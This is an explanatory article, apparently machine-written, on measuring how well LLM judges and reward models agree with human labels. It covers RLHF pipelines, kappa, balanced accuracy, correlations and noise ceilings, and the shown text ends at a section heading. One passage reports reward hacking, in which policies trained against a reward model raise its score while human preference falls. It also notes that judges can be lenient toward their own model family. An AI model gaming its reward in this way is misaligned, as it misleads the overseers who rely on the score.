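# Using agreement with human labels as a reward or ranking signal for language model outputs

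## What agreement with human labels is and how it becomes a training signal

Agreement with human labels is the usual test for a language model that grades text. The model and people grade the same outputs, and researchers count how often their grades match. A model that does well on this test then replaces people in ranking chatbots, picking the best of several candidate answers, or supplying the reward for training other language models. Developers also choose and train grading models to agree with people, so they are optimizing the same measure that is used as evidence that the models can be trusted.

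The practice exists because many outputs have no answer key. A program can check a multiple-choice answer or a sum, but not a travel blog post about Hawaii, which is one of the tasks in MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for testing chatbots (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*). Older automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text, which helps little when good answers can look nothing alike. People can judge such answers, but they are slow and expensive. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the training data for summarising Reddit posts took thousands of hours of labellers' time. Training by trial and error needs even more judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike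 and colleagues, 2017) calls direct human feedback "prohibitively expensive" for systems that learn from hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

### Labels, judges and policies

A human label is one person's rating or preference, or the combined rating of several people. An LLM judge is a large language model that scores an output or picks the better of two. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), represents the general case as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where a judge J takes n candidate outputs and returns a result R, which can be a score for each candidate, a ranking or a selection. The judgment is called pointwise when there is one candidate and pairwise when there are two.

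The judge's verdict is its final score or choice, and its rationale is the reasoning it gives for that verdict. Human raters can give rationales too. Under the MT-bench prompt for pairwise judging, the judge must first give a short explanation and then a verdict in a fixed format (A, B or tie). Agreement measures usually count only the verdict, so a judge can match a person while giving a quite different rationale.

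A reward model does the same job but outputs a single number instead of a written verdict. To build one, engineers take a language model, replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs this number, and train it on human preferences. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats LLM judges as "generative" reward models, since a written verdict can also serve as a reward. The policy is the language model being trained, and it produces the outputs being judged.

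### One preference, followed through the chain

Zheng and colleagues show an exchange in which a user asks for three examples of how the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. Answer A, from a base model with no chat training, states three times that the money supply will increase. Answer B, from a version of that model trained on conversations, has separate paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment. OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as judge, described A as repetitive and B as relevant and accurate.

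Answer B has the economics backwards. It says mortgage and car loan rates may go up when the Fed buys bonds, but such purchases normally push rates down. Most raters would probably still prefer B, because A is hardly an answer. If a rater does prefer B, the human label and the verdict are both B, and the pair counts as a match. The agreement rate is the share of pairs that match, and researchers call it accuracy when they take the label as correct.

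The same label can train a reward model. The model gives each answer a score r, and the standard formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, turns the two scores into a probability that a person prefers B:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r_B − r_A), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the person's choice. Suppose the person chose B, but the model initially scores A at 1 and B at −1. It then gives the person's choice a probability of 0.12, and the loss is 2.13. If training swaps the scores, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Adding five points to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. A reward model's score is therefore a prediction about which answer a labeller would pick, not an absolute measure of quality.

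The simplest way to use the judge on a new question that nobody has labelled is best-of-n, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n answers, the judge scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The model generates an output and receives a reward for it, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that well-rewarded outputs become more probable and badly rewarded ones less so. Most set-ups add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started as. Early work on language models used an algorithm called PPO, which needs an additional model to estimate how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that model. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each reward r with the rest of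 the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The algorithm makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely, and the reward doesn't push the middle two either way. The experiments in *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers. The method suits reward models well because they are also trained on comparisons between answers to the same question.

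If the judge has learned from labels like the one on the bond question, it will probably give a positive score to a fluent answer with three tidy examples, whichever direction the answer gives for interest rates.

### Two optimisation steps

The chain contains two separate optimisations. The first fits the judge to the human labels. Developers can train a reward model on comparisons, or they can train an LLM judge by reinforcement learning, rewarding reasoning that ends in the correct verdict. Li and colleagues list several examples of the latter. Developers can also try several models and prompts and keep the combination that agrees best with the labels, which is a cruder form of optimisation. The second optimisation fits outputs to the judge, through best-of-n or reinforcement learning. In its basic form, this step involves no human labelling.

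*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that shows the division clearly. About 40 contractors supplied the labels, and the reward model learned from rankings of outputs for 33,000 prompts. The policy then trained on 31,000 prompts without human labels, with the reward model as its only source of preferences. To test how well the reward model predicted people's choices, Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the labellers left out and 72.4% for those in the training groups. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted a labeller's choice nearly as well as another labeller would have.

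These figures come from the first step, but the second step relies on them. Most of the comparisons involved outputs from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Once that training begins, the policy's outputs shift toward whatever the judge scores highly, so an agreement rate measured beforehand may not hold.

Stiennon and colleagues measured how much agreement with human labels can fall when the outputs come from a different model. On pairs of summaries from models trained only to imitate human-written ones, ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time. On pairs from the policy trained with human feedback, it agreed about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Their reward model did better on these later pairs, agreeing 62% of the time. But as they optimised policies more strongly against an earlier version of the reward model, labellers' preference for the summaries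 first rose, then fell, and was eventually negatively correlated with the model's score. This is reward hacking, in which training raises the judge's score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

One response is to keep updating the reward model with new labels while the policy trains. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training and found that this kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model on the current policy's outputs, mixed with 10% of older data. Its labels, however, come from checking answers to mathematics problems rather than from people's preferences.

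A more direct check is to train a policy on each candidate judge and see which policy is best. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call this the gold standard and explain that few teams use it because every candidate needs its own training run and round of human evaluation. They tested only nine reward models this way, collecting 12,190 human votes on the results. Measuring agreement on a fixed set of labelled pairs is the less expensive substitute.

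### How the practice spread

This two-step method was used to train simulated robots and Atari agents before it was used for chatbots. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent's behaviour, fitted a reward function to their choices, and trained the agent on the predicted reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, which took them between 30 minutes and five hours per experiment. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summarisation in 2020, using about 65,000 comparisons, and InstructGPT extended it to general instructions. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

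All of this work needed human comparisons to train the judge. Zheng and colleagues proposed to skip that stage and prompt a strong chatbot instead. They reasoned that such chatbots had often been trained on human feedback and so "already exhibit strong human alignment". This involves some circularity, because the judge matches people partly as a result of being shaped by their preferences. To test the approach, six models answered the MT-bench questions, and 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with the labellers in 85% of cases, while the labellers agreed with one another in 81%. A judge can agree with labellers more often than they agree with one another if it tends to side with the majority, because individual labellers often depart from it.

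The 85% figure excludes ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, which leaves 859 of 1,343 votes. With all votes included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people, compared with 33% for random choice. Agreement without ties rose from 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for models far apart in strength, and the six models tested ranged from a small base model to GPT-4 itself. In best-of-n and GRPO, the judge compares several answers from the same policy, so agreement there is probably closer to 70%.

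Even so, the finding that became widely known was "over 80% agreement, the same as between humans". *FairJudge* (2026) still credits MT-bench and its sister project, Chatbot Arena, with establishing the protocols for evaluation at scale. Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. According to Lambert, the success of LLM judges in evaluation led many developers to use them instead of reward models when creating preference data, although they tend to score lower than trained reward models on benchmarks built for reward models. On 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, however, Frick and colleagues found that the best single LLM judge matched the human choice 67.7% of the time and the best reward model 66.6%.

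### Reward models and evaluation metrics

A judge that supplies rewards and a judge that measures progress both take a text and return an estimate of how good people would find it. Yet Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that two research communities have grown up around this task. They were much closer in the second half of the 2010s, when researchers in translation, image captioning and summarisation used evaluation metrics directly as rewards. The metrics of the time counted overlapping words, and models learned to score well with text that was not fluent. Metrics that compared meaning reduced this problem, and researchers began to routinely validate new metrics against human ratings before trying them as rewards.

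Reinforcement learning from human feedback came from games and robotics, with its own vocabulary. Gehrmann notes that the summarisation work of 2020 compared its reward model with ROUGE but not with the newer metrics. The InstructGPT paper (Ouyang and colleagues) cites earlier work on reinforcement learning for translation and summarisation and tests its reward model on held-out labellers, although it has been accused of doing neither. Still, in Gehrmann's sample of up to 300 papers per field and year from 2021 to 2025, citations from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the total.

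The separation can lead researchers to overlook useful existing metrics. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard translation pairs from a reward model benchmark. For translations from English into Chinese, it picked the version that people had rated higher 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger model. From Chinese into English, it scored 59% against GPT-4o's 77%, so it is not a general replacement. But the benchmark's creators had concluded that hard translations call for "more sophisticated mechanisms" without testing any translation metrics. On a second task, deciding whether a summary is faithful to its article, prompted LLM judges did worse than a metric trained on human ratings from the same dataset.

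Gehrmann still advises against merging the two fields because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A team that trains a policy on one judge's scores needs a different measure to find out whether the policy has improved.

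## How agreement between a judge and human raters is calculated

GPT-4's agreement with the MT-bench labellers was 85% when ties and inconsistent verdicts were excluded and 66% when they were included. Correcting for agreement expected by chance or giving partial credit for near misses can change the result just as much. Two teams with the same candidate judges and the same labels can therefore choose different judges if they calculate agreement differently.

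### Raw agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the number of matching items divided by the total number of items. It counts all mismatches equally. On a five-point scale, if a person gives a 5, a judge's score of 4 lowers the rate as much as a score of 1.

In pairwise judging, researchers also have to decide whether to count ties as a third label or exclude them. *MindTailor* (2026), which tests a system for emotional support, reports agreement both ways for pairs of LLM judges. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the same label (win, loss or tie) on 66% of all comparisons, and on 82% of those that neither called a tie.

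How ties are counted can change which judge ranks higher. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons ties. It matched 2,298 clear human preferences and contradicted 1,102. A method that checks answers against a list of facts matched 1,862 and contradicted 817. GPT-4.1 matched more human preferences in total, but the fact-checking method leads by 70% to 68% among comparisons where both the judge and the humans picked a winner.

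A more serious problem is that labellers can agree by chance. *RedactionBench* (2026) measures how well labellers agree on which words in a document to black out. Most words are harmless, so a labeller could reach a high agreement rate by marking every word as safe.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa subtracts the matches that the raters' label frequencies would produce by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

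P_o is the observed agreement rate. P_e is the share of items that the judge puts in a category multiplied by the share that people put there, summed over all categories. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and negative values mean less than chance. With two equally common categories, P_e is 0.5 and kappa is 2P_o − 1, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60.

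When one category is very common, P_e is close to 1, and kappa can be near zero even if raw agreement is high. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had several models label the answers of medical chatbots. Two of these judges agreed 97.58% of the time on whether the chatbot had suggested lab tests or a specialist, but their kappa was 0.000 because nearly every label was "False". *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, found the same pattern between judges and people. On violations that agents rarely commit, some judges had high raw agreement with people but a kappa near or below zero.

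Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) explains that when P_e is close to P_o, a small change in either can change kappa a lot. A low kappa on such data is therefore weak evidence that the judge is bad. Hardly any items tested whether the judge could recognise the rare case, so the 97.58% agreement is not strong evidence that it is good either.

Some researchers switch to statistics that depend less on how common each category is. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports two of them alongside kappa. Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) treats the two categories as equally common, so it equals 2P_o − 1 and ranks judges in the same order as raw agreement. Gwet's AC1 keeps the form of kappa but sets P_e to 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two raters' shares of positive labels, so the chance correction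 is small when positives are rare.

### Two judges and 83 violations

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the choice of measure determines which of two judges ranks higher. The judges check 1,000 outputs for policy violations, and 83 (8.3%) are labeled as violations. The table adds a third judge that never flags anything.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Never flags |
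|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught (true positives) | 63 | 47 | 0 |
| Violations missed (false negatives) | 20 | 36 | 83 |
| False alarms (false positives) | 133 | 69 | 0 |
| Harmless outputs passed (true negatives) | 784 | 848 | 917 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| PABAK | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
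| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.00 |

The useless judge ranks first on accuracy, PABAK and AC1. It ranks last on kappa, where B still ranks above A. A comes out ahead only in the bottom two rows.

Those two rows come from the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of violations the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of harmless outputs it wrongly flags:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + (1 − FPR)) / 2

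J = TPR − FPR

Judge A catches 63 of 83 violations, a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.76, and wrongly flags 133 of 917 harmless outputs, a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.15. Judge B has a TPR of 0.57 and an FPR of 0.08. Youden's J is the TPR minus the FPR. Balanced accuracy is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so both measures rank judges in the same order. A judge that flags outputs at random has an expected J of zero, however often it flags them.

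A catches 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra catch. A therefore scores lower on accuracy, which counts every error equally. It scores higher on balanced accuracy, which gives the two classes equal total weight and so counts one violation as much as about 11 harmless outputs here. Neither weighting is based on the actual consequences of the errors.

With two categories, kappa and J both have TP × TN − FP × FN in the numerator, and they are equal when the judge flags exactly as many items as people do. If violations are rare, a judge that flags more items than people do has a kappa below its J. Judge A flags 196 outputs and judge B flags 116, so kappa is further below J for A.

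Agreement scores also depend on the mix of items in the test set. If both judges kept their error rates on a test set that was half violations, A would score higher on accuracy (0.81 against 0.75) and kappa (0.61 against 0.49). Pairwise comparisons mostly avoid this problem because their labels are naturally balanced, and Collot and colleagues consider plain accuracy suitable for them.

### Why J matters for comparing models

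Developers often use a judge to estimate how frequently a model misbehaves. Suppose the true share of violations in a model's outputs is x. The judge flags a fraction TPR of those, plus a fraction FPR of the rest, so the measured share is

y = TPR·x + FPR·(1 − x) = FPR + J·x

For two models with true shares x₁ and x₂, the FPR term cancels:

y₁ − y₂ = J·(x₁ − x₂)

The difference a judge reports between two models is the true difference multiplied by J. Suppose two models break the rules in 5% and 10% of outputs. Judge A would report 17.6% and 20.6%, and Judge B would report 10.0% and 12.4%. Before rounding, the gaps are 3.1 points for A and 2.5 points for B. A preserves more of the difference, although B's figures are closer to the true rates. A team that knows a judge's error rates can recover the true rate x from the reported rate y with x = (y − FPR) / J.

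The argument leaves out the noise that judge A's extra false alarms add to its measured rates. With 1,000 outputs per model, the gap between the two models is about 1.7 standard errors under either judge, so A's higher J gives it practically no advantage. Judge B would do slightly better if violations were rarer, and A would if they were more common.

To include noise, Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges with random error rates and five models with true violation rates between 1% and 50%. They defined the best judge as the one whose measured violation rates put the most pairs of models in the right order. They then scored the judges on a separate labelled set and checked how often each measure ranked the best judge first. Balanced accuracy did so 75.2% of the time, accuracy 67.5%, and F1, a common measure that ignores correctly passed items, 61.7%. On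 average, the share of pairs ordered correctly was 3.3 percentage points lower for the judge chosen by balanced accuracy than for the best judge, and 6.7 points lower for the judge chosen by accuracy.

These settings probably exaggerate the differences a developer would see. TPR and FPR each ranged evenly from 0 to 1, so about half of the simulated judges were worse than random guessing, whereas the judges on a real shortlist would have much more similar rates. About 85% of the simulated models also broke the rules more often than the 8.3% in the worked example. The derivation also assumes that each judge has the same error rates on every model, as Collot and colleagues acknowledge. A judge that is lenient towards outputs from its own model family violates this assumption.

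### Whether to correct for chance

Collot and colleagues argue that kappa and related measures describe how consistently two annotators label items, whereas someone choosing a judge wants to know how accurate it is. They consider correction for chance irrelevant when the true labels are known. They also object that kappa depends on how common each class is and can fall towards zero even when a judge handles the rare class well.

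The second objection is sound, as the balanced test set showed. The first assumes that the labels are correct, but they are often opinions that differ between raters. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) treats its LLM pipeline as a third rater alongside two people and uses a multi-rater version of kappa as its main measure. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) also adds the model to the pool of annotators instead of comparing it with a gold standard. In such cases, a "false positive" may be the human's mistake, so a TPR measured against the labels isn't the judge's true TPR.

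Like kappa, J gives no credit for guessing, so the dispute is narrower than it looks. J suits a judge that will be used to compare violation rates, if experts have checked the labels carefully. Kappa is better for testing whether the judge could replace one of the raters. The four counts in the table are more useful than either, because a reader can calculate every other measure from them.

### Scores on a scale

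Many judges give a score, for example from 1 to 5. Suppose people rate four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The agreement rate is zero and Cohen's kappa is −0.23, even though the judge put the answers in the same order as the people did and scored each one exactly one point higher.

Quadratic weighted kappa, which some developers also use as a training reward, gives partial credit for near misses. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and weights each miss by the square of its distance:

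κ_w = 1 − Σ w_ij·O_ij / Σ w_ij·E_ij, where w_ij = (i − j)² / (ℓ − 1)²

O_ij is the number of items that one rater scores i and the other scores j, E_ij is the number expected by chance, and ℓ is the number of points on the scale. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, showed that the tables are unnecessary. Their simpler form is equivalent to

κ_w = 1 − (mean squared difference) / (variance of human scores + variance of judge scores + squared difference between the two means)

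In the example, this is 1 − 1 / (1.25 + 1.25 + 1), or 0.71. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses the measure for a graded score because exact matching would treat a miss by one level the same as a miss by several. The squared weights assume that the points on the scale are evenly spaced, but Vaughn and Justice note that the step from 1 to 2 on an essay scale may not equal the step from 4 to 5.

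Krippendorff's alpha is more general:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from all items and raters together. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. With two categories, a pair of ratings either matches or it doesn't, and *RedactionBench* gives the expected disagreement as

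D_e = 2·n₀·n₁ / (n(n − 1))

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of ratings in each category and n is their total. For judge A and the human labels, there are 1,721 "harmless" and 279 "violation" ratings, so D_e is 0.240. They disagree on 15.3% of items, which gives an alpha of 0.36. Judge B's alpha is 0.41, so alpha sides with kappa. The n − 1 is a correction for small samples, and *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes that its effect disappears as the number of ratings grows.

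Disagreement on a 1-to-5 scale can be measured by squared distance, which gives an alpha of 0.71 for the judge that scores one point too high. Alpha can also be calculated when ratings are missing and for any number of raters. *PRAIB* (2026) uses it to compare human peer reviewers with language models because papers have different numbers of reviews. It uses the ordinal version, in which the penalty for giving a 6 instead of a 4 depends on how many ratings fall in between.

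### Correlation and generous judges

Correlation measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones. Pearson's r divides the covariance of the two sets of scores by the product of their standard deviations:

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)²)

Pearson's r subtracts each rater's average score, which removes any constant difference between raters. A judge that scores everything one point higher than the human rater therefore has a correlation of 1. The correlation would still be 1 if the judge also halved the distances between its scores. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r calculated on ranks, so it ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

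Correlation doesn't measure whether a judge's scores are too high or too low overall, which matters when someone uses the score itself, for instance to decide which answers pass a threshold. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared scores from two small open models with human ratings. The correlations were similar, at 0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.28 for LLaMA-3-8B, but on average Qwen scored 9.5 points too high and LLaMA scored 23 points too high.

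Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) therefore use correlation only as a first filter in *Judge's Verdict*. They had 54 models score 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right, and compared the scores with those of three human annotators. Thirty-six models reached a correlation of 0.80, but only 27 of them also had a kappa with the annotators that was similar to, or higher than, the annotators' kappa with one another.

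Reporting the average scores alongside the correlation is an easy way to show whether the judge scores higher or lower than humans overall. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports average factuality scores of 3.21 from the judge and 3.17 from humans on 100 outputs, with r = 0.884. The paper also cites p-values far below 0.001 as a sign of the judge's quality, but these only rule out a correlation of zero. With 100 outputs, a correlation of 0.33 would also give a p-value below 0.001.

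### Rankings and tied scores

Kendall's τ looks at pairs of outputs. A pair is concordant if the judge and the human scores order it the same way, and discordant if they order it in opposite ways. In the basic version,

τ = (concordant − discordant) / all pairs

*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) compares the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations on invented data. Pearson is high for scores that are noisy but roughly linear, and Kendall is high for scores in perfect order along a curve. Spearman falls in between. Pearson is also sensitive to outliers. With one extreme point added to the noisy scores, Pearson is 0.99 and Kendall is 0.82.

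Tied scores are a problem for Kendall's τ. Deutsch and colleagues list six versions that handle ties differently, and none rewards a metric for correctly giving two outputs the same score. In their example, people score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. A second gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it gets the six pairs that people scored as equal wrong. A widely used version of τ gives the two metrics similar values, 0.78 and 0.77. A version that drops every tied pair gives the second metric a perfect 1.0.

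They propose pairwise accuracy instead:

pairwise accuracy = (pairs ordered correctly + ties predicted correctly) / all pairs

The first metric now scores 0.93 and the second 0.60. This calculation puts metrics with finely graded scores at a disadvantage, because they almost never produce ties. On English-to-German translations, people tied 53% of pairs and a GPT-4 judge tied 69.6%, but the trained metric Metric-X tied only 0.7%. Deutsch and colleagues therefore count two translations as tied when their scores differ by less than a threshold, which they set to give the metric its highest agreement with people.

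Ties can also inflate a correlation. Translation researchers often calculate τ separately for each source sentence and average the results. If a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, τ is undefined and the sentence is excluded from the average. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded Metric-X's scores into a few broad bands, its average correlation rose substantially, partly because hard sentences were excluded. LLM judges with coarse scales can unintentionally produce the same effect. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored answers one at a time gave identical scores to 67% of pairs. When asked to compare the two answers directly, the judge chose correctly in 78.5% of the 3,662 tied pairs whose reference scores differed.

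### How far published figures spread

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used LLM judges on medical tasks. They summarise three measures:

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

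The rows come from different sets of studies, so the medians can't be used to convert one measure into another. Tasks also vary widely within each row. The lowest raw agreement comes from matching biomedical terms with four possible labels, and the highest from a panel of four models scoring multiple-choice questions. Agreement also depends on which human labels the judge is compared with. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

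In *DischargeSim* (2025), clinicians judged which of two simulated nurses had done better in each of 49 hospital discharge cases. The LLM judge agreed with them 79.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.591. Kappa is lower because it corrects for chance agreement, which must have been 0.50 here, the figure for two options used equally often. Li and colleagues present this result as a case of kappa falling because one category dominates, but the study's figures don't support that reading.

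### How many items a test needs

Suppose a judge agrees with people on 85 of 100 items. The standard error of that rate is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 0.036

and the usual 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side, or 78% to 92%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, runs from 77% to 91%. If the task is a balanced choice between two answers, the corresponding kappa is 0.70, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.81. On the scale that Han and colleagues use, that stretches from "moderate" to "almost perfect". Narrowing the interval to two points on either side would take about 1,200 items.

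*DischargeSim* had 49 cases, so its 79.6% has a Wilson interval from 66% to 89%. This interval covers most of the range that the healthcare review found across 13 studies.

A small set also makes it hard to tell which of two judges is better. Suppose one judge matches the human labels on 85 of 100 items and another matches them on 80. If only the first matches on ten items and only the second matches on five, two equally good judges would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time by chance.

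When violations are rare, the number of violations in the test set matters more than the total number of items. Judge A's test set has 1,000 items, but its TPR of 0.76 is calculated from only 83 violations and has an interval from 0.66 to 0.84. A set of 100 items with the same mix would contain about eight violations, and missing one more would lower the TPR by about 0.12. In simulations by Collot and colleagues, larger labelled sets led to better choices of judge with every measure, but the gains largely levelled off after 1,000 to 2,000 items.

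## How the human labels are collected, combined and used as a ceiling

A larger test set gives a more precise agreement rate, but people disagree about many of the items, so an item's human label depends on who rated it and how the researchers combined the ratings. People also sometimes disagree with their own earlier ratings. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) asked five experts in AI for chemistry to rate 35 answers from a drug discovery assistant. Five of the answers were repeats, and the experts gave a repeated answer the same rating 82% of the time.

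### One judge, several agreement rates

Researchers can compare a judge with one rater, with the majority vote of several, with their average score, or with the whole distribution of their ratings. Suppose five people each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, and they are unanimous on 60 pairs and split three to two on the other 40. A judge agrees with the majority on all 60 unanimous pairs and on 24 of the 40 split pairs. The table gives the judge's agreement rate under four definitions of the human label, next to the rate for an average member of the panel.

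| Human label | Judge | Average rater |
|---|---|---|
| One other rater, picked at random | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| Majority of all five raters | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Majority of four raters, with one left out (ties count half) | 81.6% | 72.0% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 100% | 100% |

The judge agrees with the majority of all five raters no more often than a typical rater does, but that comparison favors the rater, whose own vote helped form the majority. Leaving out that vote puts the judge almost ten points ahead. Dropping the pairs on which raters disagreed makes every rater's agreement with the majority look perfect.

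Majority votes also need a rule for ties. Granqvist and colleagues used three-point scales and took the lowest of the tied scores, which pulls the labels towards harsher ratings. A vote can also hide differences in how raters understood the question. When the experts judged whether the assistant had stayed within its intended scope, one marked 1 of 30 answers as "below target" and another marked 13. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.63 for completeness but between 0.12 and 0.27 for the other three qualities they rated. Averaging can produce a score that no rater chose, such as a 3 when one rater gives an answer 1 out of 5 and another gives it 5.

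To compare a judge with the whole distribution of human labels, researchers need the judge to give a probability instead of a single verdict. If people split three to two in favour of output A over output B, a judge that gives A a probability of 0.6 has a squared error of zero. A verdict for A has an error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, and a verdict for B has an error of 0.36.

How to divide a labelling budget between items and raters depends on the type of label. The Decoder, reporting on research into benchmark design, notes that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few. Evaluations based on majority votes need many items with fewer raters each, while those that measure the full range of opinion need fewer items and many more raters per item.

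### The noise ceiling

Disagreement among raters limits how high a judge's agreement rate can go. Suppose every pair has a better answer, and each rater picks it with probability p = 0.85, independently of the other raters. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745

A perfect judge agrees with a rater whenever the rater is right, which is 85% of the time. A judge that picks the better answer with probability q agrees with one rater at a rate of

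pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.15 + 0.7q

Each extra point of accuracy therefore adds only 0.7 points of agreement, and an agreement rate of 80% corresponds to an accuracy of 93%. Majority votes contain less noise, so they raise the ceiling:

| Human label | Perfect judge | Judge as accurate as one rater |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 85.0% | 74.5% |
| Majority of three | 93.9% | 80.7% |
| Majority of five | 97.3% | 83.1% |

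Under these assumptions, a judge that agrees with individual raters more than 74.5% of the time is more accurate than one rater, though still some way from superhuman. The majority vote of three ordinary raters would agree with a fourth rater 80.7% of the time, and the vote of five would agree with a sixth 83.1%. Any method that averages out individual errors will exceed the rate of agreement between two humans.

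MT-bench labellers agreed with each other 81% of the time without ties. By the same formula, this gives p = 0.89, so a perfect judge would agree with a single labeller 89% of the time. GPT-4's agreement with the labellers was 85%, which is between these two figures.

This calculation assumes that raters make independent errors, but they usually find the same items hard. Suppose all raters get the same half of the pairs right, and each has a 70% chance of being right on each remaining pair. Average accuracy is still 85%, but two raters agree 79% of the time. A researcher who assumed that all pairs were equally hard would infer an accuracy of 88% and set the ceiling too high. A majority vote of five raters would be right 92% of the time, not 97%.

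If all the raters make the same mistakes, human-human agreement does not measure their accuracy. Suppose they all choose wrongly on the same 15% of pairs and correctly on the rest. They agree with one another on every pair, so a perfect judge, which matches them on only 85%, scores lower than a human rater. A judge that makes exactly the same mistakes as the raters scores 100%.

Researchers can check whether annotators' errors are independent only when they have better labels to compare with. They can do this with CIFAR-10H, in which crowd workers sorted small images that already had reference labels into ten categories. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average worker matched the reference labels 94% of the time. At that accuracy, independent errors spread evenly over the other nine categories would give a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.87, and the measured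 value was 0.88. Independence is therefore a fair approximation for this task, but nobody has comparable reference labels for which of two essays is better.

### Items with more than one reasonable rating

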